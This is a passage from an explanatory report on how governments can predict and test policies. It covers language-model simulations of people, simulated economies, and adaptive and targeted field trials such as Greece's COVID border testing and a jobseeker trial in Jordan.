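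Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave 19 new studies to people from that dataset and to their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only the person's demographics and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, so the 500 answers added almost nothing. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 94 per cent of outcomes, and in studies that tested knowledge the twins tended to answer everything correctly.

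Twins were less accurate for people with strong political views and for people with lower incomes and less education. This matters to governments because benefits and training schemes are often meant for people with low incomes or little education.

Better information about each person seems to make AI predictions more accurate. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate them. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, copies given only demographics matched the person's own answer 60 per cent of the time, and copies given both the interview and the surveys matched it 73 per cent of the time. When asked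 again two weeks later, the people repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time. The gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7, about the same as the gap in people's own consistency.

The results differ from the first study's partly because the questions were different. Peng and colleagues gave the twins new tasks, such as judging algorithms used in hiring, while Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes to politics, religion and family, which people tend to reveal in a long interview. When the copies played economic games with real money at stake, the interviews and surveys didn't help. The copies' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money, and they predicted individual choices no better than the average of all players did.

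Even an accurate copy of each person does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect. In five experiments, Park's best copies ranked the effects well but overestimated their size by a median factor of 4.9. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on 11 messages about climate change, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted people's answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, as a ministry without trial results would have to, the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine cases.

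The errors were worst for behaviour. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action in the experiment. Among simulated people the correlation was 0.39, and it was 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values to actions. Because simulated people's actions follow their beliefs much more closely, a ministry that tested its reminder letters on them would tend to pick the most convincing letter, even if a less convincing one would get more real people to pay.

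### Simulated economies

The methods described so far forecast each person's response separately, much as a trial measures it. They can't show what happens when a policy changes wages or prices for everyone, and trials can't easily show this either. To study these wider effects, researchers have built artificial economies and used software to find the best policy.

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, designed a small world in which simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some workers are better at building than others, and all of them dislike effort. The system learns on two levels:

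1. Each worker learns by trial and error how to get the most money for the least effort, given the current taxes.
2. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket and shares the revenue equally. It learns, also by trial and error, which rates give the best result for the whole economy, such as a high product of equality and output.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, so the workers adapt to each new tax and the planner has to allow for it. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to cut their tax bill, and the planner had to find tax rates that worked despite this.

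In a very simple economy, the planner found the tax rates that economic theory recommends. In the more complex one, according to a 2020 version of the work, its taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on equality multiplied by output. But when human players replaced the simulated workers, the AI's taxes did only about as well as Saez's. The simulated economies were tiny, and some had only four workers.

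In some later simulations, language models play the workers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to 100 simulated workers incomes and backgrounds drawn from American census data, and had another language model propose changes to the federal tax brackets. Within the simulation, the proposed taxes produced higher welfare than Saez's formula. The models can generate plain-language reasons for the workers' choices, but if the simulated workers put more weight on earnings than people do, as Park's copies did, they will overreact to taxes. Nobody can check the result against a real country because no country has tried those taxes.

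### What governments actually use

Most government simulators are older and simpler than AI models. The European Commission runs EUROMOD, which uses survey data on households in each member state to calculate what every household would pay and receive under a proposed tax or benefit. The arithmetic usually assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. It can show officials who would gain and who would lose on the first day without a trial, but not whether more people would work.

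Some cities model behaviour too. Barcelona officials used a digital twin of the city to judge its *superilles*, blocks of streets with restricted traffic. The pandemic had changed how people travelled, so the original forecasts were useless. The Policymaker's *Digital (t)winning* (2024) reports that officials used the twin to estimate how the city would have fared without the scheme, and found no relevant difference in air quality. Spanish courts had earlier refused to halt the works partly because of the expected health benefits. The finding may be right, but it depends on the twin's model of traffic, because the city without the scheme can't be observed. The same article reports early pilots in New South Wales and suggests running such tools alongside existing methods for years and recording their predictions.

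In China, Hangzhou's City Brain simulates traffic before changing the signals. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Trial and error reduction*, credit it with raising average speeds by about 15 per cent, but give no comparison with similar streets or cities. They also report that the World Bank uses AI in simulations of subsidies. They argue that governments with tight budgets can no longer afford to learn from costly mistakes and should test policies in a simulation first.

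### Whether simulation can replace the trial

Some researchers go further and claim that one model can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language" (quoted in Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). If that were true, a ministry could skip the trial and avoid its cost, its delays and the ethical problem of giving some people a worse version of the policy.

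Models seem to predict results by generalising from similar cases. Sceptics say they can only restate behaviour that people have already recorded, but Vivalt's models forecast results that were not yet public when their training ended, and did so better than the average of other trials would have. There is also evidence for the sceptics' claim, since Peng's twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a famous experiment on it but not in a new one. Generalising from similar cases works for another reminder letter, but probably less well for a kind of benefit that nobody has paid before, which is also where officials most need predictions.

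A more practical objection is that simulations show effects too easily. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. A ministry that relied on such a simulation would approve many policies that have no effect. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to decide what to test, and human data to confirm it.

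Simulation can also add to a trial's data. Suppose a ministry has measured results for some people and only profiles for others. It averages the model's predictions for the second group, then corrects that average by the model's average error in the first. A poor model adds little precision but does not bias the estimate. For the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues found that this method multiplied the effective size of the measured sample by 1/(1 − 0.75ρ²). Here 0.75 is the share of people with only predictions, and ρ is roughly the correlation between predictions and results after the usual adjustments.

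The best pilot-trained models reached a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 between predicted and measured outcomes, which improves precision about as much as enlarging the sample by 13 per cent. Matching the precision of a doubled sample would take a ρ of 0.71, even with unlimited predictions. A plain regression on four questions about vaccines did about as well as the language models. In Ghana, spreading the measured people over all the villages instead of concentrating them in 45 would have improved precision as much as measuring 2.7 times as many people.

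The usefulness of a model's general knowledge also depends on the outcome being predicted. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates that a language model's general knowledge is as useful as data on about 20 people for predicting an American's hourly wage, and about 600 for predicting home ownership. A ministry can't know in advance which case its policy resembles, so it should check. The tax office could randomly choose two of the 15 letters it dropped because of the forecast and add them to its trial, which would require another 23,600 people. If they do as well as the five letters it kept, the forecast is probably no use for letters of this kind, and the office should go back to the other 13. If they do worse, officials can rely on the forecast more next time, and might use it to set the share of people who get each letter at the start of an adaptive trial.

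## Moving people towards the better version during the trial

A forecast can set the starting shares in an adaptive trial, but officials need a rule for changing them once results arrive. The best rule depends on the trial's aim. *Experiments for policy choice* (Kasy, 2026) distinguishes three aims: measuring the effect of every version, getting good results for the people in the trial, and choosing the best version for everyone afterwards.

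Suppose the tax office is trying six reminder letters. To measure all six equally well, it should send each to the same number of people. If it wants as many people in the trial as possible to pay, it should switch people to the leading letter as soon as the lead looks real. If it mainly wants to find the best letter, it should send most people one of the few that could still be the best, since knowing exactly how bad the worst one is won't change the decision.

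Policy regret is how much worse the version finally chosen is than the truly best version. If the best letter gets 19 per cent of people to pay and the office adopts one that gets 18 per cent, policy regret is one percentage point among everyone who receives the letter from then on. In-sample regret is how much worse people in the trial did on average than if all of them had received the best letter.

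### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and suits officials who want to help the people in the trial. It works in waves:

1. Give each version one imagined success and one imagined failure, which treats every success rate as equally plausible.
2. After each wave, add the real successes and failures. After r successes among m people, the plausible success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + m − r. Its average is (1 + r)/(2 + m), and it gets narrower as more people receive the version.
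3. Draw one plausible rate for each version at random and note which is highest. Repeat this thousands of times. The fraction of draws that a version wins is p, the probability that it is the best.
4. Send a share p of the next wave to that version.

If 18 of 100 people respond to letter A and 25 of 100 to letter B, letter B wins about 88 per cent of the draws, so 88 per cent of the next wave gets it. An office can also include a forecast in the first step. For example, if it expects 19 per cent to respond and trusts this as much as results from 100 people, it starts with 19 imagined successes and 81 imagined failures.

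As results accumulate, the share of people on the weaker versions shrinks towards zero. The total number sent to them grows only with the logarithm of the trial's size, and no rule can do fundamentally better for participants in the long run. But the trial then yields almost no new information about those versions, including any that fell behind through bad luck. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, explain that this slows the fall in the chance of choosing the wrong version. If every version keeps a fixed share, each extra thousand people cuts that chance by roughly the same proportion. Under Thompson sampling, the trial eventually has to double in size for a similar cut.

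### Exploration sampling and a trial in India

Kasy and Sautmann propose a modified rule, exploration sampling, for choosing the best version. It starts from the same probabilities p but gives each version the share

q = p(1 − p) / (sum of p(1 − p) over all versions)

The factor 1 − p reduces the leader's share, so more people go to its closest rivals. The leader never gets more than half of a wave. If its probability is P, the other versions' probabilities add up to 1 − P, so the factor 1 − p is at least P for each of them. Their products therefore add up to at least P(1 − P), which is the leader's product. With only two versions, the two products are equal, so the rule always splits people evenly.

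The researchers tried the rule with Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that advises farmers by phone, and the government of the Indian state of Odisha. To enrol rice farmers, the charity needed them to answer five questions in an automated call. It wanted to know whether to call in the morning or the evening, and whether to send a text message first. Starting on 3 June 2019, the team called a new wave of 600 numbers about every two days. After 17 waves it had called 10,000 numbers, with these results:

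| Call | Numbers called | Completed calls | Probability of being best | Next 600 under Thompson sampling | Next 600 under exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am, text an hour before | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75.4% | 452 | 272 |
| 6:30 pm, text a day before | 1,485 | 18.0% | 12.6% | 76 | 161 |
| 10 am, text a day before | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7.3% | 44 | 99 |
| 6:30 pm, text an hour before | 1,081 | 16.8% | 2.7% | 16 | 39 |
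| 6:30 pm, no text | 366 | 14.5% | 1.1% | 7 | 16 |
| 10 am, no text | 903 | 16.1% | 0.9% | 5 | 13 |

The last two columns show how each rule would have divided one more full wave. For the leader, p(1 − p) is 0.754 × 0.246, or 0.185, and the six products add up to 0.409. The leader would therefore get 0.185/0.409, or 45 per cent, of the wave, which is 272 people, compared with 452 under Thompson sampling. The runner-up would get 161 people instead of 76, which would help show whether it is really worse than the leader.

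The evening call without a text did worst, but it is slightly more likely to be the best version than the morning call without a text. It had reached only 366 people, so its true success rate is less certain.

In all, 1,804 farmers completed the call. Kasy and Sautmann estimate that an equal split would have produced 1,715, so the adaptive rule enrolled about 89 more farmers while the trial was running. The trial did not measure whether the advice improved harvests.

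The leader's 1.3-point gap over the runner-up is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the trial did not prove by the usual statistical standard that the leader is better. The leader has a one-in-four chance of not being the best, but if it isn't, the true best is probably only slightly better. A rough calculation from the table puts the expected policy regret of adopting the leader at about 0.15 points, or 15 completed calls in every 10,000. This evidence is enough for an official who needs to make a decision, but a researcher who wants to establish the size of the gap would need many more calls.

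### How much a better choice is worth

To compare the rules, Kasy and Sautmann took the average results of three published field trials as the true success rates. They then simulated each trial 100,000 times under each rule, with the original number of people. The figures for regret are in percentage points:

| Simulated trial | Rule | Policy regret, 2 waves | Policy regret, 10 waves | Chose the best version, 10 waves | In-sample regret, 10 waves |
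|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for water disinfectant, Zambia | Equal split | 0.51 | 0.51 | 93.3% | 17.8 |
| | Thompson | 0.22 | 0.13 | 98.2% | 4.2 |
| | Exploration | 0.17 | 0.08 | 98.9% | 7.0 |
| Incentives for seasonal migration, Bangladesh | Equal split | 0.55 | 0.54 | 74.9% | 12.0 |
| | Thompson | 0.48 | 0.43 | 80.1% | 2.1 |
| | Exploration | 0.45 | 0.39 | 82.0% | 2.5 |
| Subsidies for malaria tablets, Kenya | Equal split | 0.86 | 0.85 | 52.9% | 7.4 |
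| | Thompson | 0.74 | 0.61 | 58.9% | 2.8 |
| | Exploration | 0.70 | 0.60 | 59.2% | 3.1 |

Exploration sampling always has the lowest policy regret. In the disinfectant trial, its regret is about 85 per cent lower than that of an equal split. But the equal split's regret is only half a percentage point, so the reduction means 43 more successes for every 10,000 people who later get the policy. In the malaria trial, it means 25 more. With ten waves in the malaria trial, exploration sampling's regret is 0.01 percentage points lower than Thompson sampling's, or one more success per 10,000 people.

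The gains are small because when an equal split leads to the wrong choice, the chosen version is usually almost as good as the best one. In the malaria trial, an equal split led to the best version only 53 per cent of the time, yet the average loss was less than a point.

The gains for people in the trial were much larger. In the disinfectant trial, which had about 1,000 participants, exploration sampling cut in-sample regret from 17.8 points to 7.0, which means about 108 more successes. The better final choice adds 43 successes per 10,000 people, so it outweighs those 108 only if the policy later reaches over 25,000 people. A national tax office will easily reach that many, so it should choose its rule to improve the final decision. A town running a scheme for 3,000 families has more reason to use Thompson sampling to help the families in the trial.

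The simulations assume that all results from one wave arrive before the next begins and that success rates stay constant throughout the trial. They also ignore clustering, although some of the original trials did not assign people independently.

### A theorem that failed

Kasy and Sautmann also offered a mathematical guarantee that, as the number of waves grows, exploration sampling assigns half of all people to the best version, and the shares assigned to the other versions settle at fixed values. They claimed that expected policy regret then shrinks as fast as possible under any rule that assigns half the people to the best version.

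Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, found and repaired errors in the proofs about the shares and showed that the claim about policy regret is false. The ideal split depends on the true success rates, which the rule has to learn during the trial. With enough versions, there is always some set of true rates for which every rule falls short of the ideal speed.

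Rare disasters are a second problem for the proof. A rule could assign people to the versions in the ideal shares in almost every trial but, with probability 1/T, assign nearly everyone to the worst version, where T is the number of waves. The shares would still settle as T grows, because the disasters become rarer. But the chance of a wrong decision couldn't shrink faster than 1/T, which is much slower than the rate in the theorem.

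Kasy and Sautmann accepted the criticism in November 2021 in a *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*. The corrected theorem keeps the result about the shares. Under it, the rule is still the fastest possible among those that give the best version half the people, but "fastest" now refers to how quickly the probability that another version is best shrinks, given the data. The corrected result also shows that, given the data, the expected policy regret is never larger than the probability that the leader is not the best.

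For the Indian trial this bound is 25 points, while the expected regret is roughly 0.15, so the bound would not have reassured an official much. The refutation also matters little in practice. Kasy and Sautmann point out that the proof that a counterexample exists works only if the number of versions has at least 348 digits, though they presume that examples with fewer versions can be found. The best reason to use the rule is still the simulations, which don't depend on the theorem.

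### Dropping a version halfway

A simpler design changes the shares only once. *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) studies trials that start with an equal split, drop the version with the worst results partway through, and divide the remaining people equally among the other versions. With K versions, the first stage includes a fraction K/(2(K − 1)) of the people. With six versions and 10,000 people, that is 6,000 people, or 1,000 per version. The other 4,000 go to the five remaining versions, 800 to each, so each of those versions ends up with 1,800 people instead of the 1,667 it would get from an equal split.

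Imbens and colleagues prove that with three or more versions, policy regret shrinks faster under this design than under an equal split as the trial grows, whatever the true success rates are. The proof assumes a very large trial and outcomes that follow bell curves with equal spread. To check whether the result holds for messier data, they simulated a fundraising trial in which donors received one of four letters. Only 2 per cent gave anything, and those who did gave $44 on average. In small simulated trials the two designs made about equally many mistakes, and in larger ones the design that dropped a letter made fewer.

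A trial with only two versions can't drop one and still compare them, and an equal split is hard to improve on. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether people pay, other researchers have proved that no design does better than an equal split across all possible success rates. An office comparing a new letter with the old one should therefore split people equally, unless it wants fewer of them to get the worse letter.

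Some policies involve choosing an amount from a range instead of choosing between a few versions. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2026) shows how to use the first wave of a trial to design a second wave that measures whatever matters most for the final decision. Higbee applied the method to data from Progresa, a trial in which Mexico paid families to keep their children in school. He estimates that a redesigned second wave would have cut policy regret by up to 70 per cent, and the resulting subsidies would have raised the graduation rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The gain is much larger than in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations, but it depends on an economic model of how families respond to payments. The method also needs a large first wave, because a small one can lead to a poorly designed second wave.

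### What adapting does to the measurements

Changing the shares has a statistical price. Suppose that two versions each succeed half the time, and that each starts with one person. The rule drops a version whose first person fails, while a version whose first person succeeds gets a second person. For either version there are three possibilities:

| What happens | Chance | The version's average |
|---|---|---|
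| The first person fails | 1/2 | 0% |
| The first succeeds, the second fails | 1/4 | 50% |
| Both succeed | 1/4 | 100% |

The expected average is 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 50 + 1/4 × 100, or 37.5 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. Each person's record is correct, and over many such trials half of all participants succeed. The average is biased because the rule stops collecting data after bad luck but continues after good luck, so later results dilute only the good luck.

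In a trial with thousands of people, the bias is usually much smaller, but it is worst for versions that the trial moves people away from early. If the existing policy is one of these, the new version will look better than it is.

The standard remedy is inverse probability weighting, which counts each result in proportion to one over its assignment probability. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives the formula for a version z in a trial of T people:

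estimate for z = (1/T) × sum of Y/e over everyone who received z

Here Y is a person's result and e is the probability, given the results up to then, that the person would get version z. If someone had a 20 per cent chance of getting the version they got, their result is counted five times.

The formula works in the example only if the rule is less drastic. Suppose a version gets a second person with a probability of 80 per cent if its first person succeeds and 20 per cent if the first person fails. The expected value of the ordinary average is then 42.5 per cent. With weighting, a second person's success counts as 1.25 after a first success and as 5 after a first failure, and the expected estimate is exactly 50 per cent.

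Single estimates can still be absurd. If the first person fails and the second succeeds, which happens one time in 20, the estimate is (0 + 5)/2, or 250 per cent. A common improvement is to predict each person's result using only earlier data, then apply the weights only to the prediction errors. In the example, predicting 50 per cent for the second person cuts the variance of the estimate by about a third.

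Weighting works only if each person has some chance of being assigned to every version. Once a rule drops a version, e is zero for everyone who arrives later, and no weight can make up for their absence from that version. Very small probabilities are almost as bad. In the table for the next wave in India, the morning call without a text has a share of 2.2 per cent under exploration sampling, so each success would count about 46 times, compared with 111 times under Thompson sampling.

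Officials can avoid this by setting a floor on each version's share. With six versions and a floor of 5 per cent each, the office assigns 30 per cent of each wave equally and the other 70 per cent according to the rule. In the Indian example, the leading version would then get 220 of the next 600 people instead of 272, and the weakest would get 39 instead of 13. No result would count more than 20 times. Assigning a tenth of claimants in equal, fixed shares to check a proxy outcome also provides a floor, but with six versions it is only 1.7 per cent each.

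Correct weights still don't give a correct margin of error, because in an adaptive trial one person's result affects who gets what later. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, show that after Thompson sampling an ordinary t-test, the usual check for whether a difference is due to chance, can raise false alarms far too often. They study the average result the algorithm would achieve, which matters if a government wants to leave it running permanently. Their method estimates each version's success rate, simulates the algorithm thousands of times with those rates, and widens the margin of error to allow for mistakes in the estimates. In a test based on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys, its margins contained the true value about as often as they should, while the standard methods' margins missed it too often. If the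 data come from an adaptive trial, the method also requires enough exploration, which a floor guarantees.

*Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) derives margins of error for the average effect of a version. In large trials these margins are, if anything, too wide, and they are exact if the version has the same effect on everyone.

Researchers often don't check how large the bias is. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of adaptive trials, nearly all about medicine. Of the 32 studies where statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) was relevant, 26 measured it, but only 8 of 35 measured whether the estimates were biased.

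The review also contains an extreme example of the conflict between helping participants and measuring effects. In a simulated trial with 116 people, an adaptive rule designed to benefit participants sent 87.9 per cent of them to the better version. The trial then had only a 23.7 per cent chance of detecting that this version was better, because only about 14 people were left on the other version for comparison. An equal split had a 90 per cent chance.

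Adapting does not always reduce statistical power. In another simulation, with 600 people, an adaptive design sent 58.4 per cent of them to the better version and detected the effect 85.0 per cent of the time, against 74.2 per cent for an equal split. But the adaptive design accounted for personal characteristics and used a more refined analysis, whereas the equal split used a plain t-test, so the better analysis may explain much of the gain in power.

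### Adding a language model's forecasts

The forecasts that help officials choose versions before a trial can also help during it. Shi and Li (2026), in *RHOPE*, published in November, combine them with adaptive assignment as follows:

1. Before each wave, a language model forecasts the result of every person under every version.
2. After the wave, the method uses the measured results to correct the average forecast for each version, much as Batistoni and colleagues did for the Swedish vaccination trial. The less closely the forecasts match real results, the less weight they get.
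3. To set the shares for a wave, the method calculates which split of all the remaining people would leave the lowest expected policy regret. It repeats this calculation for each new wave.

In theory, the forecasts reduce the guaranteed upper limit on policy regret by a fraction ρ²(1 − 1/K), where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and results and K is the number of versions. Having the forecasts before assigning people to versions also helps a little, but most of the benefit comes from more precise estimates.

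Shi and Li tested the method on laboratory data about how 627 lines of cancer cells respond to seven drugs. They report policy regret relative to an equal split:

| Rule | Policy regret (equal split = 100) |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | 52 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling, a close relative of exploration sampling | 46 |
| Planning for the remaining people, without forecasts | 43 |
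| The same, with forecasts from Claude Opus 5.5 (correlation 0.31) | 39 |
| The same, with forecasts from a simple regression (correlation 0.16) | 54 |
| TS-SPAS, a rule with a proof of optimality for large trials | 216 |

Most of the improvement comes from adapting at all, and good forecasts add only a little. Poor forecasts did more harm than good, although Shi and Li's theory for very large trials implies that forecasts cannot hurt. TS-SPAS has been proved optimal, yet it did more than twice as badly as an equal split. This is another reason for officials to simulate a rule with realistic numbers before trusting a theorem about it.

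Cells in a laboratory are an easier case than people, and Shi and Li's main tests assumed that the correlation between forecasts and results was already known. For a policy trial, the best guide is the correlation of 0.39 that Batistoni and colleagues reached for vaccination after training models on a pilot. With six versions, the formula then gives a cut in policy regret of about 13 per cent. If regret is half a point, as in two of Kasy and Sautmann's simulated trials, that would mean about six more successes for every 10,000 people. The tax office could estimate the correlation from its first wave of results and leave out the forecasts if the correlation is too low.

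## Giving different people different versions

An adaptive trial can find the best single version, but sometimes no single version is best for everyone. A targeting rule gives different versions to people with different characteristics, for example one reminder letter to younger taxpayers and another to older ones.

Targeting helps only when the best version differs between groups. Suppose half of a tax office's late payers are under 40. With letter A, 20 per cent of the younger half and 16 per cent of the older half pay. With letter B, 17 and 19 per cent pay. Sending either letter to everyone gets 18 per cent to pay, while sending A to the young and B to the old gets 19.5 per cent. Now suppose 20 per cent of the young and 19 per cent of the old pay with A, against 17 and 18 per cent with B. A's advantage is three points among the young and one point among the old, but everyone should get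 A because it works better for both groups.

Targeting would help in this second case only if A were scarce. If the office could send A to only half of its late payers, it should choose the young, who gain three points from it while the others gain one. In 2020 the Greek government targeted coronavirus tests because it had too few of them. An aid organisation in Jordan targeted help for jobseekers because it expected different people to need different kinds.

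### Learning what works for small groups

Officials can learn a targeting rule during a trial by repeating four steps:

1. Sort people into groups by characteristics on record before the trial, such as age or work history.
2. Estimate how well each version works in each group.
3. Send more of each group to the version that seems best for that group.
4. Add the new results and estimate again.

The second step is the hard one, because groups are small and, as Gelman's calculation showed, differences between groups are difficult to detect. A group of 20 people will often produce an impressive success rate by luck. The usual remedy is to borrow strength from the other groups. If a version succeeds r times among m people in a group, the estimate is

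(a + r)/(a + b + m)

where a and b act as imagined successes and failures, as in Thompson sampling. Here they come from the other groups' results. If cash gets 5 per cent of people into work on average, the model might set a at 5 and b at 95. A group in which 3 out of 20 people found work then has an estimate of 8/120, or 6.7 per cent, instead of the 15 per cent in its own results. A group with 75 successes out of 500 also has a raw rate of 15 per cent, but its estimate is 80/600, or 13.3 per cent, because it has enough people to count for itself.

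The model estimates a + b from how much success rates vary across groups. The more they vary, the smaller a + b is, and the more each group's estimate depends on its own results rather than the average.

### Testing travellers in Greece

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe Eva, the system they built to choose whom to test. It ran at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November, as follows:

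1. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and sexes.
2. Once a week, Eva used recent test results to sort travellers into a small number of types.
3. Every day, it estimated what share of each type was infected, borrowing strength across types.
4. It divided each entry point's tests among the types due to arrive. Most tests went to the types with the highest estimated infection rates, but Eva kept some for types on which it had little data.
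5. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, while the travellers isolated themselves, and Eva updated its estimates.

Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, and travellers came from more than 17,000 regions, so most regions had far too few tests to be judged on their own. Infection rates could also jump within days, so Eva used only the last 14 days of results, as Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*. If it had tested only the types of traveller that looked risky, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and would have missed an outbreak among them.

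In August and September, Eva processed about 41,830 forms a day, and Greece tested 16.7 per cent of arriving households. The researchers compared the number of infections it found with what other rules would have found using the same number of tests:

| Eva compared with | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 times as many | 1.36 times |
| Testing by the home country's cases per head | 1.45 times | 1.09 times |
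| Testing by its deaths per head | 1.37 times | 1.13 times |
| Testing by its share of positive tests | 1.25 times | 1.14 times |

Greece did not run any of these other rules, so the researchers calculated their results by inverse probability weighting. In an invented example, 100,000 travellers arrive over two weeks. A risky type has 10,000 people, 50 of them infected, and a safer type has 90,000, 90 of them infected. The government has 18,000 tests and gives 9,000 to each type. It finds 45 infections among the risky travellers and 9 among the others, or 54 in all.

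Random testing would have covered 18 per cent of each type, but the government tested 90 per cent of the risky type and 10 per cent of the safer one. Each infection found in the risky type therefore counts as 18/90 = 0.2, and each one found in the safer type counts as 18/10 = 1.8. The total is 45 × 0.2 + 9 × 1.8 = 25.2, which is what random testing would find on average.

The method needs no control group, but almost two-thirds of its estimate for random testing comes from nine infections. If the government had happened to find 12, the estimate would have been 31, and targeting would have looked 1.9 times as good as random testing instead of 2.1. Greece could have checked the calculation by assigning a tenth of its tests at random. A random test found about 54 per cent as many infections as one of Eva's, so this would have reduced the number of infections found by roughly 5 per cent at most.

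The advantage of targeting shrank in October because fewer tourists came and the share Greece could test was about two-thirds higher. In the invented example, 50,000 tests would find 70 infections if given at random and 90 if targeted, only 1.3 times as many. With enough tests for everyone, targeting would find no extra infections.

Eva's advantage over the rules based on national statistics came mostly from better data. Bastani and colleagues trained models on each country's reported cases, deaths and tests to predict whether more than 0.5 per cent of its travellers were infected. The models did little better than chance. Reported cases typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days, and the researchers suspect that tourists were younger, richer and more willing to take risks than the people tested in their home countries. The comparison is slightly unfair to the national statistics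 because it used Eva's own estimates as the truth, so any errors in those estimates made the statistics look less useful. Even so, testing a small number of the right travellers every day was more useful than sophisticated analysis of the national figures.

The results cover infections found at the border, and nobody measured how many infections the system prevented inside Greece. Ministers also used Eva's estimates when they decided to require a negative test before travel from ten countries, a requirement that cut non-essential travel by about 39 per cent. They did not automate that decision because they wanted to weigh other factors too.

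### Helping jobseekers in Jordan

Eva allocated a single resource, but the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, had several kinds of help to offer in Jordan and wanted to know which suited whom. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes the committee's trial, which enrolled 3,770 people (1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians) between February and November 2019. Everyone received a small payment and a flyer. The control group got nothing more, while the other three groups each got one addition: 65 dinars in cash (about $92), advice on interviews and workers' rights, or a planning calendar with text-message reminders.

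The researchers sorted people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and whether they had ever had a paid job. Within each group they used Thompson sampling with a floor, which they call the tempered Thompson rule. It sets the share of people on an option at

(1 − γ) × p + γ/k

Here p is the probability that the option is the best for that group, k is the number of options, and γ is the fraction of people the rule splits equally among the options. With four options and a γ of 0.2, every option gets at least 5 per cent of every group. If cash has a 60 per cent chance of being best for a group, 53 per cent of that group's new members get cash (0.8 × 60 + 5). In the long run this minimum can reduce precision, because an option that stays at 5 per cent has a standard error about twice as large as under an equal split.

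Six weeks after each person enrolled, an interviewer phoned to ask whether they had a wage job, and the algorithm was designed to maximise the share who said yes. That share was 4.9 per cent in the control group, and none of the three kinds of help made a clear difference. The algorithm therefore had little information to adapt to, and overall it assigned about 25 per cent of participants to each kind of help and to the control group. By the end, though, it was assigning almost 60 per cent of one group of less educated women without work experience to receive cash. Compared with an equal split, adapting the assignments raised employment among the participants by only about 0.2 percentage points.

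The estimated gain from using a targeting rule afterwards was larger. Giving everyone the best single option would raise six-week employment by 0.6 percentage points over no help, and giving each group its own best option would raise it by 1.7. Targeting adds about one point, a fifth of the control group's employment rate. The evidence is weak, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.7 for the single option, and from a gain of 0.1 to 3.4 for the targeted rule. Choosing separately for 16 groups also can't look worse than making a single choice when both use the same estimates. Pooling information across groups reduces this built-in advantage, but only a test on new people would show whether the gain is real.

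Cash had a large effect on refugees' employment and earnings, but the algorithm never received the data that showed it. At six weeks, refugees who got cash were 1.3 percentage points more likely to have a job than those in the control group, a difference indistinguishable from chance. The gap was 5.2 points after two months and 3.8 points after four, on a base of 5.2 per cent. At four months, their earnings were also 65 per cent higher. None of the options helped Jordanians find more work.

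Timing explains only part of this. The share of refugees in the control group who reported a job rose from 2.7 per cent in the six-week survey to 9.1 per cent in the two-month survey, less than three weeks later. Caria and colleagues think refugees were reluctant to mention informal work to a stranger. The two-month interviewer was the person who had enrolled them, and many of the extra jobs paid just under the legal minimum wage. The algorithm may therefore have been optimising mostly for formal jobs, which the help did little to provide. In a simulation that took the two-month effects as true, an equal split raised employment from 11.2 to 12.4 per cent, and the adaptive rule raised it to 13.4, almost doubling the gain.

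Before the trial, the organisation's staff predicted that cash would work best. They were right about the ranking, but the 16 local staff typically expected 20 per cent of people on cash to have a job after six weeks, far above the actual rate. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when forecasting experiments.

### Good results now or a good rule later

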